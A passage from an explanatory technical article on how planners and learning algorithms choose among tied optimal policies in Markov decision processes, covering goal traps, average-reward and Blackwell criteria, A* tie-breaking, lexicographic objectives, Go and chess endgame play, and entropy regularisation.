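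An optimal policy that depends only on the current state still exists in the harder case. Feinberg attributes the proof for finite models to Blackwell and Krylov. But a planner can't find one just by checking in each state that the chosen action ties for best.

### Traps in planning for a goal

Planners face this problem when they maximise the probability of reaching a goal. *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor. The costs of inserting control rods and adjusting the coolant are hard to estimate, and the cost of a failed shutdown is even harder to estimate. A designer can avoid estimating them by setting all action costs to 0 and giving a reward of 1 for a successful shutdown. V*(s) is then the highest probability of success from state s. But inserting the rods and raising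 them again becomes a zero-cost loop.

Free loops cause two problems. First, a planner that knows V* exactly may still choose a policy that goes round in circles, as on the grid. Second, the planner may never find V*. Many planners start with optimistic estimates and lower them by applying Bellman's equation repeatedly. Suppose an agent can move between two states for free, and the only way out costs 1 and leads to the goal. If the estimate for both states is 1, moving to the other state appears to be worth 1 and leaving appears to be worth −1, so no update ever lowers the estimates.

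Kolobov and colleagues call a group of states like this a trap. It contains no goal, and the actions that currently look best connect its states to each other but never lead out. A permanent trap has no way out, while a transient trap, like the one in the example, has one that looks worse than staying. Their algorithm, FRET ("find, revise, eliminate traps"), applies Bellman updates until the estimates stop changing, looks for traps, lowers the values of the states in them, and starts again.

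In the example, an agent that loops forever earns 0, while one that leaves for the goal earns −1, so looping would be optimal if we simply maximised reward. Kolobov and colleagues therefore consider only policies that are certain to reach the goal from the start state, and choose the best of those. They answer the objection that a rational agent should prefer the higher reward by arguing that the two approaches agree if the reward for reaching the goal is large enough. Their definition, they add, saves the designer from working out how large that is.

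On the grid, moves towards the goal are among those that look best, so the loops there are not traps in this sense. To avoid them, the planner only has to choose carefully between tied actions. The last step of FRET does this by working outwards from the goal. It marks the goal as finished, then looks for an unfinished state with a best action that has some chance of leading to a finished state. It assigns that action to the state, marks the state as finished, and repeats. On the grid, it might assign "right" to (3,4), then "right" to (2,4), then "up" to (2,3), and so on. Each move leads to a cell that already has a way to the goal, so the result is always one of the 100,352 policies without loops.

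### Average reward

For tasks that never end, designers often compare policies by their gain, the long-run average reward per step. In *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, Ortner proved that policies with the best gain combine as freely as optimal policies do under discounting, provided that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other. We can then take some states' actions from one optimal policy and the rest from another, or choose at random between their actions on each visit, without lowering the gain.

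Policies with equal but suboptimal gain don't combine in this way. In one of Ortner's examples, the agent alternates between two states whatever it does. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Two policies that each get the reward of 1 in a different state both have a gain of 1/2, but combining them can produce a gain of 1 or 0.

In another example with two states, the condition on reaching every state does not hold. "Stay" gives a reward of 1, while "jump" gives 0 and takes the agent to either state with equal chance. An agent that stays in the first state and jumps from the second has a gain of 1, because it soon lands in the first state and remains there. The reverse policy has a gain of 1 for the same reason. If we combine the "jump" from each policy, the agent jumps forever and has a gain of 0.

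Ortner calls an MDP that meets his condition "unichain", but the word usually has a weaker meaning. *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (Gast, Gaujal and Khun, 2022) takes a definition from the literature in which each policy need only have a single group of states among which the agent keeps circulating, and the agent may leave other states for good. This weaker condition is not enough for Ortner's result. Suppose that both end states in Grand-Clément's example send the agent back to s₀, and the good one gives a reward of 1. "Always action 1" and "always action 2" each yield a reward of 1 every three steps, but a policy that combines them by taking action 1 in s₀ and action 2 everywhere else never yields any reward.

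The stronger condition is rare in tasks like the running grid. Even if the agent returned to the start each time it reached the goal, some policies would leave it bumping into a wall forever. The condition would hold if every move had a small chance of going in any direction.

"Always action 1" has the best gain in this looping version of the example even though it chooses badly in s₂, a state that the agent doesn't visit. A stricter requirement rules it out. Gast and colleagues call a policy Bellman optimal if its actions also attain the maximum in a version of Bellman's equation for average reward. When the best gain g* is the same from every state, the equation is

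g* + h*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h*(s′) ]

Here h*(s) measures how good state s is as a starting point compared with other states. A Bellman optimal policy has to take action 2 in s₂ but can take either action in s₀. Every Bellman optimal policy has the best gain, but the converse is false. This distinction disappears under discounting.

The distinction matters for definitions that mention "the" optimal policy. Gast and colleagues found an example in research on restless bandits, in which a manager can work on only a few of many projects at a time, and even idle projects change. A standard method adds a penalty λ for working on a project and tests whether the optimal policy works in fewer and fewer states as λ rises. If it does, each state has an index, roughly the penalty at which work stops being worthwhile, and the manager works on the projects with the highest indices.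 But when several policies are optimal for the same λ, the definition doesn't specify whether all of them must follow this pattern or only one, or which kind of optimality it requires. Gast and colleagues require the pattern to hold for every choice of Bellman optimal policies, which guarantees that each index is unique.

### Bias and Blackwell optimality

A finite loss makes no difference to a long-run average. An agent that wastes its first thousand steps can have the same gain as one that wastes none. The bias of a policy captures this difference by adding up how far the reward at each step lies above or below the gain:

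b^π(s) = E[ Σ (r_t − g^π) ]

If the sum oscillates instead of settling, we use its long-run average. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the best gain.

Some policies that tie on gain also tie on bias. Suppose one policy receives a reward of 1 on the first step, another receives a reward of 1 on the second, and neither receives any other reward. Their total rewards are equal, so they tie on both gain and bias, but the first policy has the higher discounted return for any discount factor below 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1, so only the first policy qualifies. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe an infinite sequence of criteria that begins with gain and bias, where each criterion compares only the policies that tied for best under all the earlier ones.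 Blackwell optimal policies are those that remain after every comparison, and at least one always exists.

The table shows how many ties each criterion removes in the grid where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 elsewhere. It counts the deterministic policies that are optimal from every cell, assuming that the agent stays at the goal and receives no further reward.

| Criterion | Optimal deterministic policies |
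|---|---|
| Gain | 1,073,741,824 |
| Bias | 100,352 |
| Blackwell | 512 |

Every policy has a gain of 0, because a single reward of 1 averages to 0 over an infinite run. The bias is then the total reward, so a bias-optimal policy must reach the goal. A Blackwell optimal policy must also take a shortest route. The 512 policies that remain produce the same rewards at the same times, so no criterion based only on rewards can distinguish them.

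### When a learner can confirm its answer

A learning program doesn't know the rewards or the transition probabilities and has to estimate them by trying actions. Boone and Tuynman investigated when such a program can stop and name an optimal policy with a limited chance of being wrong, such as 5%. For tasks where the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, they found that the program can be guaranteed to stop eventually if and only if the task has exactly one Bellman optimal policy. This result is the same for gain, bias and Blackwell optimality.

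Naming either of two tied policies would be correct, but the learner doesn't know that it faces a tie. Any amount of data it collects also fits tasks in which one policy is very slightly better. Boone and Tuynman prove that if a task has more than one Bellman optimal policy, at least two of them can each become the only policy with the best gain after an arbitrarily small change to the task. They first subtract a tiny amount from the reward of every action that the chosen policy doesn't take. They then adjust the transitions and rewards slightly so that the agent keeps returning to every state, and a bad choice in any state therefore lowers its average reward. A learner that stops and names the first policy in the tied task would often do the same in a nearly identical task where only the second is optimal, and the learner's 5% guarantee has to hold in that task too.

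Even when a task has only one bias-optimal policy, a learner may be unable to confirm which policy it is. In one family of tasks that Boone and Tuynman describe, one policy earns an average of 2 in the long run and an immediate reward of 3 from one of the states. Another earns an average of 2 + θ, where θ is an unknown number close to 0, with no immediate reward. If θ is positive, the second policy is best. If θ is 0 or negative, the first is best, though at 0 this is only because of its higher bias. Every task in the family therefore has exactly one bias-optimal policy. But when θ is 0, the learner cannot rule out a tiny positive value with any amount of noisy data, so it can never confirm that the first policy is best.

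A learner can still arrive at the right policy without being able to confirm that it is right. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, treats differences below a tolerance as ties and uses the next criterion to choose between the policies that remain. The tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. Estimation errors shrink faster than the tolerance, so they eventually stop breaking true ties. Because the tolerance itself shrinks towards zero, any real difference eventually exceeds it. The probability that HOPE recommends a wrong policy therefore falls towards zero.

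If the running grid sent the agent back to the start after each run, it would have many Bellman optimal policies, and a learner with no prior knowledge of the task could never confirm that it had found one. A learner that knew in advance that every step carries the same penalty would be better placed, because it could rule out the slightly altered tasks on which the proof depends. Boone and Tuynman suggest looking for near-optimal policies instead. If the user accepts any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best, the learner doesn't need to know whether "up" and "right" tie exactly, and it can stop once its estimates are accurate enough.

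## Tie-breaking rules written into planning programs

Even a planner with the exact Q* has to output a single action, and the code that picks it often breaks ties by accident. A typical loop goes through the actions in order, stores the best value so far, and replaces it only when it finds a higher one. It therefore follows a fixed-order rule and picks the first of the tied actions.

On the running grid, if the list of moves puts "right" before "up", the agent goes right three times and then up three times, because "right" ties for best in every cell the agent visits before the last column. Only the relative order of these two moves matters, so 12 of the 24 possible lists produce this route and the other 12 send the agent up three times and then right three times. No fixed list produces any of the other 18 shortest routes. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in the loop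 also switches the agent to the other route, because the program then keeps the last maximum it finds.

The order of the list matters only if the program detects a tie. It detects ties on the running grid because the values are whole numbers, which computers store exactly. But suppose the step costs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on route A, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on route B. A program that works back from the goal in double-precision arithmetic gets 0.6 for route A and 0.6000000000000001 for route B, so it takes route A wherever that route appears in the list.

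### Rounding errors in the gambler's problem

The gambler's problem, from the *Dynamic Programming* chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, shows both effects. A gambler bets on coin flips until he has $100 or nothing. Before each flip he stakes a whole number of dollars, which can't exceed what he has or what he still needs to reach $100. He wins the amount of his stake if the coin lands heads, which happens with probability 0.4, and loses his stake otherwise. The reward is 1 for reaching $100 and 0 for everything else, without discounting, so V*(s) is the highest possible probability of reaching $100 from a capital of s dollars.

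*The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact values and shows that it is optimal to stake the most the rules allow, the smaller of s and 100 − s. The odds favour the casino, so the gambler does best to finish with as little betting as possible. With $50, for example, he should stake everything, and he wins with probability 0.4.

The policy in Sutton and Barto's figure also stakes $50 there, but with $51 it stakes only $1. To see why this is just as good as staking $49, we can write out both action values:

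- Q*(51, 49) = 0.4 + 0.6 V*(2)
- Q*(51, 1) = 0.4 V*(52) + 0.6 V*(50)

We know V*(50) = 0.4, and staking the maximum from $52 and from $2 gives V*(52) = 0.4 + 0.6 V*(4) and V*(2) = 0.4 V*(4). Substituting these values makes both action values at $51 equal to 0.4 + 0.24 V*(4), or about 0.403. Staking $1 first, which still leaves $50 for an all-or-nothing bet after a loss, is worth exactly as much as trying for $100 straight away.

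The same algebra works for every capital s from $51 to $74. Staking s − 50 ties with staking 100 − s. From $26 to $49, staking 50 − s, which takes the gambler to $50 if he wins, ties with staking everything. Sutton and Barto describe their policy as "optimal, but not unique" and attribute the whole family of optimal policies to ties like these.

A program computes the values of tied stakes from different numbers and usually stops before those values have fully converged, so they differ by tiny amounts, sometimes in favour of the larger stake and sometimes the smaller. Weatherwax (2007), in *gam Script*, solved the problem with a program that considers the stakes one at a time, starting from $1. The program reproduced the policy in the book when it switched to a new stake only for an improvement of more than 10⁻⁸. Switching for any improvement produced a different policy, and reversing the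 order of the stakes produced another.

Weatherwax reports a "trivial policy" when the reversed order and the threshold are used together. The largest stake comes first in the reversed list and no other stake beats it, so the program should be choosing the largest stake every time. But the script records an action's position in the list instead of the stake, so the largest stake would appear in the plot as 1 at every capital. This is probably why the policy looked trivial.

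A Python version, *Chapter04 gamblers_problem* (2018), includes a comment about rounding the action values to five decimal places to resemble the book's figure. Rounding usually restores the ties, and the program then takes the smallest tied stake. Rounding is less reliable than a threshold on the difference because it can separate nearly equal values. For example, 0.1234549 and 0.1234551 differ by only 0.0000002, but they round to 0.12345 and 0.12346. Both methods also treat different values as tied if the difference is small enough.

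Which actions are on the list can matter even more than their order. Sutton and Barto allow a stake of $0, which leaves the capital unchanged and so ties with the best stake at every capital. A program that takes the first maximum in a list beginning with 0 would never bet, so it would never win. This is the endless postponement described in the previous section. Weatherwax's script avoids it by starting the list at $1, with a comment that a stake of zero seems unreasonable.

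### Policy iteration that does not stop

Policy iteration is a planning method that alternates between computing the value of the current policy in every state and changing the policy to take the action that looks best under those values. It stops when the policy no longer changes. Sutton and Barto point out a bug in this stopping test. The program may run forever, switching between equally good policies. They leave the fix as an exercise.

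Suppose a program has already found an optimal policy for the running grid but breaks ties at random. Each round, it draws a new action for each of the nine tied cells, and it stops only if all nine draws match the previous policy. That happens with probability 1/512, so the program needs another 512 rounds on average. On the 10 by 10 grid, which has 81 tied cells, it would need about 2.4 × 10²⁴ rounds.

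A program without randomness can also cycle if it only approximates the values. The remaining error might make "up" look better whenever the current policy goes right, and "right" look better whenever it goes up.

The simplest fix is to keep the current action unless another is strictly better. Each change then raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so the program can never return to an earlier policy. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so it must stop. The program can also be written to stop when the values no longer improve, even if the policy is still changing.

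If the computed values contain errors, "strictly better" has to mean better by more than some margin δ that exceeds the error. The program may then stop at a policy that is slightly worse than optimal. With discount factor γ < 1, if no action would improve on the policy by more than δ in any state, the policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most δ/(1 − γ). For δ = 0.000001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.0001.

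When a program keeps the current action in a tie, its starting policy acts as a tie-breaking rule. If the program starts from any of the 512 optimal policies on the running grid, it returns that policy unchanged.

### Which path A* finds, and how much work it does

A* search looks for a cheapest path from a start to a goal without computing the value of every state. It gives each state it discovers a score

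f = g + h

where g is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to that state, and h is an estimate of the remaining cost, called the heuristic. At each step, A* takes the discovered state with the lowest f and expands it, which means that it generates the neighbouring states and scores them. The search ends when the goal has the lowest f. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the path that A* returns is optimal.

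On the running grid, we can set h to the number of columns plus the number of rows left to cross. A cell reached after two steps then has g = 2 and h = 4, and a cell reached after five has g = 5 and h = 1. Every cell has f = 6, so the tie-breaking rule alone determines the order in which the search expands cells.

Programs commonly break ties by favouring either a low h, which means cells close to the goal, or a high h. If several cells still tie, the program might take the one it discovered first ("oldest") or last ("newest"). The table shows the results on the running grid for a program that generates neighbours in the order up, right, down, left, keeps the first of several equally good paths to a cell, and stops as soon as it generates the goal.

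| Tie-breaking rule | Route returned | Cells expanded |
|---|---|---|
| Low h, then oldest | up, up, up, right, right, right | 6 |
| Low h, then newest | right, right, right, up, up, up | 6 |
| High h, then oldest | up, up, up, right, right, right | 14 |
| High h, then newest | right, right, up, up, right, up | 14 |

Tie-breaking can change the route and the amount of work separately. If we prefer low h and change "oldest" to "newest", the route changes but the work doesn't. If we keep "oldest" and change low h to high h, the route stays the same but the search expands 14 cells instead of 6, or 98 instead of 18 on the 10 by 10 grid. A program that prefers low h heads straight for the goal, while one that prefers high h expands all the cells at one distance before it moves closer.

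*Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (Fukunaga, 2026) shows that preferring low h is not always the right choice. It compares nine standard rules: oldest, newest and random, each used alone, after a preference for low h, or after a preference for high h. For every pair of rules, Fukunaga constructs one task where the first expands fewer states and another where the second does, and the difference can be arbitrarily large. If a rule is random, the comparison uses its average number of expansions.

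His proof uses a simple task in which the start leads to many states with equal f. Only one leads to the goal, and the rest are dead ends. By choosing each state's h and the order in which the search discovers the states, we can make one rule pick the useful state first and the other pick it last. With M dead ends, the search expands 2 states under the first rule and M + 2 under the second. The heuristic in these tasks never overestimates, so the poor performance doesn't come from breaking the usual requirements for A*.

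The same problem occurs on ordinary grids. In one of Fukunaga's examples, the start opens onto an L-shaped corridor that leads to the goal and a square room with no other exit. The first cell of the corridor and the first cell of the room have the same f and the same h. A search that breaks ties by lowest h and then by oldest cell enters the corridor and expands 10 cells. If it picks the newest cell instead, it enters the room. As long as the room has unexpanded cells, at least one of them has a lower h than the first cell of the corridor, so the search expands all 17 cells of the room before it turns back. It expands 27 cells in total, every cell except the goal.

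If we swap the grid's rows and columns but keep the order in which the program generates neighbours, the results reverse, and "newest" expands 10 cells while "oldest" expands 27. Each version has only one shortest path, so the choice of rule changes how many cells the program expands but not the route it finds. In a larger version with an 11-by-11 room, the rules expand 24 and 146 cells respectively.

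If the heuristic is exact near the goal, preferring low h can be the best way to break ties. Suppose every step costs 1, h is positive everywhere except at the goal, and the lowest f in the search has reached the cost of the best path. Let m be the lowest h among the states tied for the lowest f. Fukunaga proves that if h is exact for all the states with this f whose h is m or less, a search that prefers low h needs exactly m more expansions, and no rule needs fewer. On the running grid, this condition holds from the start, where m = 6. In the example with the room, it fails because h ignores the walls and underestimates the distance to the goal from the cells in the room.

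A much weaker condition is enough to make preferring high h the worst choice, meaning that no other tie-breaking rule can expand more states. The condition is that every state with the best f and an h of 1 is next to a goal. This always holds on a grid where h counts the remaining columns and rows, whatever obstacles the grid contains.

Both results depend on equal step costs. Suppose two paths to the goal cost 20 each. One has a step of 10 followed by ten steps of 1, and the other has a step of 1 followed by a step of 19. After expanding the start node, a search that prefers low h takes the eleven-step path, because its first step leaves a remaining cost of only 10, and it needs ten more expansions. A search that prefers high h takes the two-step path and needs only one more expansion.

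Giving the heuristic less weight also stops tie-breaking from affecting how many states A* expands. Fukunaga proves that if f = g + αh with α below 1, and h is positive at every state except the goal, all tie-breaking rules expand the same states. But this doesn't reduce the number of expansions. With α = 0.5 on the running grid, every cell except the goal has an f below 6, so A* must expand all 15 of them. The route still depends on the order in which A* expands tied cells.

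### Adding a second objective

If the choice between tied routes matters to the user, the designer can specify a second objective. A lexicographic objective ranks routes by the first objective and uses the second only to separate routes that tie on the first, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. A planner can find the actions that are optimal for the first objective, discard the rest, and solve the task again for the second. If tied actions can form a loop, the planner also has to make sure that the resulting policy reaches the goal.

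Suppose (2,2) on the running grid is wet and the user would prefer the agent to stay dry, but only if that takes no extra steps. The lexicographic planner keeps only the eight shortest routes that avoid (2,2), so it needs a third objective or a fixed-order rule to choose between them. If the second objective were instead to minimize turns, only two routes would remain. The state would then have to include the agent's last move, because the current cell alone doesn't determine whether the next move is a turn.

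A common shortcut is to add a small multiple of the second cost to the first and solve the task once. The multiplier has to be small enough that no reduction in the second cost can outweigh an increase in the first, and we can calculate how small that is.

Let C₁ be the first cost of a route, C₂ its second cost, and ε the multiplier, so the planner minimises C₁ + εC₂. Let p be the route with the lowest second cost among those that are optimal for the first objective. Suppose that the first cost of any other route q is either the same or at least Δ higher. If it is higher, then

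[C₁(q) + εC₂(q)] − [C₁(p) + εC₂(p)] ≥ Δ − ε[C₂(p) − C₂(q)]

The planner prefers p as long as the right-hand side is positive. If the second cost is between 0 and K per step and p has L steps, C₂(p) − C₂(q) can't exceed KL. It is therefore enough that

ε < Δ / (KL)

Among routes that tie on the first cost, the term εC₂ then selects those with the lowest second cost, as a lexicographic planner would.

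For the running grid, Δ = 1 because a route that isn't optimal takes at least one extra step. If entering a wet cell has a second cost of 1, then K = 1 and L = 6, so ε must be less than 1/6. This bound can't be relaxed in general. Suppose every cell of the grid is wet and a dry path outside it reaches the goal in seven steps, at a cost of 7. A route through the grid costs 6.6 when ε = 0.1, so the agent still takes a shortest route, but it costs 7.2 when ε = 0.2, so the agent takes the longer path.

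The bound also assumes that the second cost can't be negative. A large enough bonus for entering a cell could send the agent back and forth forever, as a badly chosen shaping reward can.

For a discounted task that never ends, the total second cost is at most K/(1 − γ), so the condition becomes ε < Δ(1 − γ)/K. Here Δ is the gap between the best return from the start and the best return of any deterministic policy that doesn't achieve it. A designer often can't calculate this gap without solving the task first. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the first cost is always a whole number and there is no discounting, Δ is at least 1. But if costs vary continuously, the gap can be tiny. With a gap of 0.0004 and a route of 18 steps, ε would have to be below about 0.00002, and with smaller gaps the weighted second cost could be smaller than the rounding errors. Comparing the two objectives separately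 avoids this, although the program still needs a margin for deciding when the first values tie.

A second criterion can also reduce the work of a search. By Fukunaga's account, Corrêa, Pereira and Ritt proposed in 2018 that A* order states first by f and then by g plus an adjusted remaining cost. The adjustment adds a small ε to the cost of every action, so that among ways to finish with the same original cost, the search favours those with fewer steps. They proved that this minimises the number of expansions if h never falls by more than the cost of a step. But the program needs the exact adjusted remaining cost, which it would usually have to search for, so they also tested practical approximations.

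### Go programs that gave away points

The designers of game-playing programs have had to add a second objective for a different reason. In Go, the player with more points wins, and the margin makes no difference to the result. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, maximised its chance of winning. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program was known to play suboptimal moves near the end of games, and attributes this to AlphaGo's reward, which counted only wins and losses.

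If AlphaGo could have computed the exact result of every position under perfect play, all moves that preserved a win would have had a value of 1. A move that kept a ten-point lead would have tied with one that let it shrink to eight. But AlphaGo could only estimate its chance of winning, so such moves were only nearly tied.

Morandin and colleagues' model of the win probability shows how close such estimates can be. If a player expects to finish α points ahead, the model gives a win probability of

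1 / (1 + e^(−βα))

where β measures how certain the expected margin is. With β = 1, a player ten points ahead wins with probability 0.99995, and one eight points ahead with probability 0.99966. Giving away two points therefore costs 0.0003, which can easily be smaller than the error in the estimates. In a close game, going from one point ahead to one point behind lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27.

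Programs sometimes give away points for reasons other than a near tie. For example, a move that gives up two points but removes the opponent's last chance of a comeback may raise the probability of winning. The program is then pursuing its objective correctly, and a tie-breaking rule would make no difference.

In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf, the developer of the Go program SmartGo, describes how AlphaGo's play also deteriorated when it was losing. In its fourth game against Lee, it made threats that were easy to answer and that cost it points or future opportunities. Kierulf attributes this to AlphaGo's search, which averaged the results of many simulated continuations. In some of them the opponent ignored the threat, so a useless threat seemed to improve AlphaGo's chances slightly.

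When SmartGo is in a bad position, it internally adjusts the komi, the points White receives as compensation for moving second, until it has a good chance of winning. It then chooses a move as if the adjusted komi were real. Kierulf thought this would work poorly for AlphaGo, because its value network had learned to recognise which player was ahead but not by how much.

Morandin and colleagues developed SAI to play Go on a 9 by 9 board. Its network learns to estimate both α and β, so the program can calculate its chance of winning under any komi. To provide suitable training data, the researchers started some practice games from the middle of earlier games and changed the komi to make the position even.

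When SAI is far ahead, it can evaluate moves as if the game were closer. If we subtract ten points from the score of the player who is ten points ahead, with β = 1, keeping the full lead gives a win probability of 0.5 and letting it shrink to eight gives 0.12, so the two moves are now easy to distinguish. In its most extreme setting, SAI always treats the position as even and plays to gain every point. In less extreme settings, it averages the win probability over a range of imaginary scores. In a human assessment, SAI made fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero, the program on which it was based.

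Morandin and colleagues consider the seemingly simpler approach of training a program to maximise the score directly unlikely to work. A single point can change the winner, which they expect would make training unstable. They describe a compromise in KataGo, another Go program, which maximises a weighted sum of its win rate and the expected value of a nonlinear function of the score.

SAI's adjusted scores and KataGo's weighted sum are not lexicographic objectives. Two moves can differ in win probability by less than any weight a designer is likely to give the score, so the program may sometimes choose a move with a slightly lower chance of winning if it gains more points. A strict lexicographic rule would avoid this by using the score only to break exact ties in win probability, but it would hardly ever use the score, because two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal.

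### Leela Chess Zero's won endgames

Chess programs that learn only from wins, draws and losses show the same indifference. One example is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses the methods of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a thread started by user 123 on the program's forum, Dietrich Kappe wrote that its endgame results were quite good but the games were "just ugly". Another user explained that it gave away pieces when it predicted that this would not affect the result.

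This is only users' opinion, but *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested how often the program's endgame moves changed the result. It used tablebases, which contain the exact outcome of every position with a few pieces left, and counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that delayed a win counted as correct.

With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Leela made no mistakes in three-piece positions. With a king and pawn on each side, it made 423 mistakes in about 4.7 million positions, or roughly one in 11,000. A program can therefore wander in a won position and still almost always get the right result.

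The tablebases also let us distinguish exact ties from near ties. Two moves that both preserve a win are exactly tied, however long each win takes. A winning move and a drawing move have different values, but Leela can estimate them as nearly equal or rank them in the wrong order. In one position that Haque and colleagues analysed, the network gave a drawing king move a value of 0.91 and a winning one a value of 0.85. The search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct the choice.

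Leela's developers added an output, the "moves left head", that predicts how many moves remain in the game. In the forum thread, Kappe recommended it for steering the program towards quicker results. It supplies the second objective that the original reward lacked, much as a penalty per step would on a grid that rewards only reaching the goal. As in Go, though, the program has to weigh this prediction against uncertain estimates of the result. Another user in the thread recalled that an earlier attempt to make Leela's endgames look better had weakened its play.

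Moves that are equally good against a perfect opponent may have different values against one who makes mistakes. In the same thread, Warren D. Smith discussed a tournament game in which Leela gave up its queen in a position that was probably a draw with perfect play, whether or not it kept the queen. Smith thought that keeping the queen would have left reasonable chances of winning against a player who might make a mistake. If the designer models the opponent as fallible, the two moves have different values, and the program doesn't need a second objective to choose between them.

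Delay can also turn a won chess position into a draw, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If the state includes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, Q* accounts for this rule, but moves that still leave enough time to win remain tied. Even a perfect player that cared only about the result could therefore wait until the last safe moment. Haque and colleagues left open how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule.

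## How learning algorithms settle on one optimal policy

Unlike planners that break ties with a fixed-order rule, many learning algorithms have no explicit tie-breaking rule. They store a probability for each action and adjust these probabilities gradually, so the optimal policy they reach can depend on the objective, the update rule and the initial probabilities. If the objective rewards randomness, there is only one optimal policy.

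### A penalty that leaves one best policy

Entropy regularisation changes the objective by adding a bonus for randomness or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. In the version with a penalty, the agent loses τ times the KL divergence between its action probabilities and those of the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ, the temperature, sets how much the penalty counts. For a single choice, the objective is

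Σ p(a) Q(a) − τ Σ p(a) log[p(a) / p_ref(a)]

Suppose two different distributions tied for the highest score. Their average would earn the average of their rewards, but its penalty would be smaller than the average of their penalties, because KL divergence is strictly convex. The average would therefore beat both, which is a contradiction. So there is only one best distribution, and it is

p(a) = p_ref(a) e^{Q(a)/τ} / Σ p_ref(b) e^{Q(b)/τ}

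For example, suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. At a temperature τ of 1, the regularised optimum gives them probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. At 0.2 the probabilities are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and as τ falls to 0 they approach 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The optimum is unique at every positive temperature, but its expected reward is below the maximum because it sometimes takes the worst action.

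In a task with several steps, the agent also has to consider the penalties it will pay later. We replace Q with a "soft" action value, Q_τ, which includes them:

Q_τ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_τ(s′)

V_τ(s) = τ log Σ p_ref(a | s) e^{Q_τ(s, a)/τ}

*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a discounted MDP with bounded rewards has exactly one optimal policy at each positive temperature τ. If the MDP is finite, these policies converge as τ falls to 0 to the optimal policy with the smallest expected total penalty. This convergence result requires at least one optimal policy to have a finite penalty, so it does not apply if the reference policy never takes an action that every optimal policy needs.

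### Uniform over paths

On the running grid, with no discounting and a reference policy that picks each of the four moves with equal probability, we can work out this limit by counting. The moves are deterministic, so the expected sum of the penalties along a run equals the KL divergence between the agent's distribution over whole runs and the reference policy's. We can therefore treat the task as a single choice between runs and use the formula above:

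P(run) ∝ P_ref(run) × e^{return/τ}

A run of L steps has a return of −L and a probability of (1/4)^L under the reference policy, so its weight is (e^{−1/τ}/4)^L. Because this weight depends only on L, all 20 shortest routes have the same probability at every temperature, and longer runs become rarer as the temperature falls. At τ = 0.2, the 100 seven-step runs, which each bump into a wall once, are together less than 1% as likely as the 20 shortest routes. As τ approaches 0, only the shortest routes remain, each with probability 1/20.

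We can also write this limit as a rule for each cell. If the agent has m moves right and n moves up left to make, it can finish in C(m+n, m) ways, of which C(m+n−1, m−1) begin with "right". Dividing the second number by the first gives

P(right) = m / (m + n)

At the start, where m = n = 3, the agent goes right with probability 1/2. At (2,1) it has two moves right and three moves up remaining, so the probability is 2/5, and at (3,1) it is 1/4. From (4,1) it can only go up. The probability of going right three times and then up three times is 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, as it should be.

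An agent that is uniform over actions instead chooses between the two tied actions with equal probability in every tied cell. The table compares both approaches with a fixed-order rule that puts "right" first.

| Rule | Three right, then three up | Staircase starting with "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over paths | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| Uniform over actions | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Right first | 1 | 0 |

The agent that breaks ties by coin toss takes the route along the bottom and right edges more often than the staircase because that route passes through three tied cells, while the staircase passes through five.

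Under entropy regularisation, the agent that is uniform over paths has the lowest total penalty because penalties add up over the whole run. A coin toss between two tied moves has a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69), and a forced move has a penalty of log 4 (about 1.39). The agent that tosses coins reaches an edge early more often, so it makes more forced moves. Its average total is 5.46, compared with 5.32 for the agent that is uniform over paths and 8.32 for the right-first agent.

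Discounting changes the result slightly. At (3,2), "up" leads to a cell with two shortest routes to the goal and "right" leads to a cell with one, so the probability of "right" is 1/3 in the undiscounted limit. With γ = 0.9, later penalties count for less, and the probability rises to 0.35.

With a uniform reference policy, the penalty equals an entropy bonus minus a constant τ log 4 per step. Leaving out the constant doesn't change the limit on this grid, but at temperatures above about 0.7 the bonus for moving at random exceeds the step penalty of 1, so wandering forever is optimal.

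### Using two temperatures

Taking the temperature to zero in the usual way can make some optimal actions very rare. Jhaveri and colleagues show this in a task with three states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a uniform reference policy. Both actions are optimal in one state, but as the temperature fell, their program's estimated policies settled on only one of them.

That result is a numerical estimate, and in the exact limit the other action still has a nonzero probability. To see how small that probability can become, suppose the agent chooses between two doors and then presses one of two buttons at every step, forever. Behind the left door, both buttons give a reward of 1. Behind the right door, the green button gives a reward of 1 and the red button gives nothing. Both doors have a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

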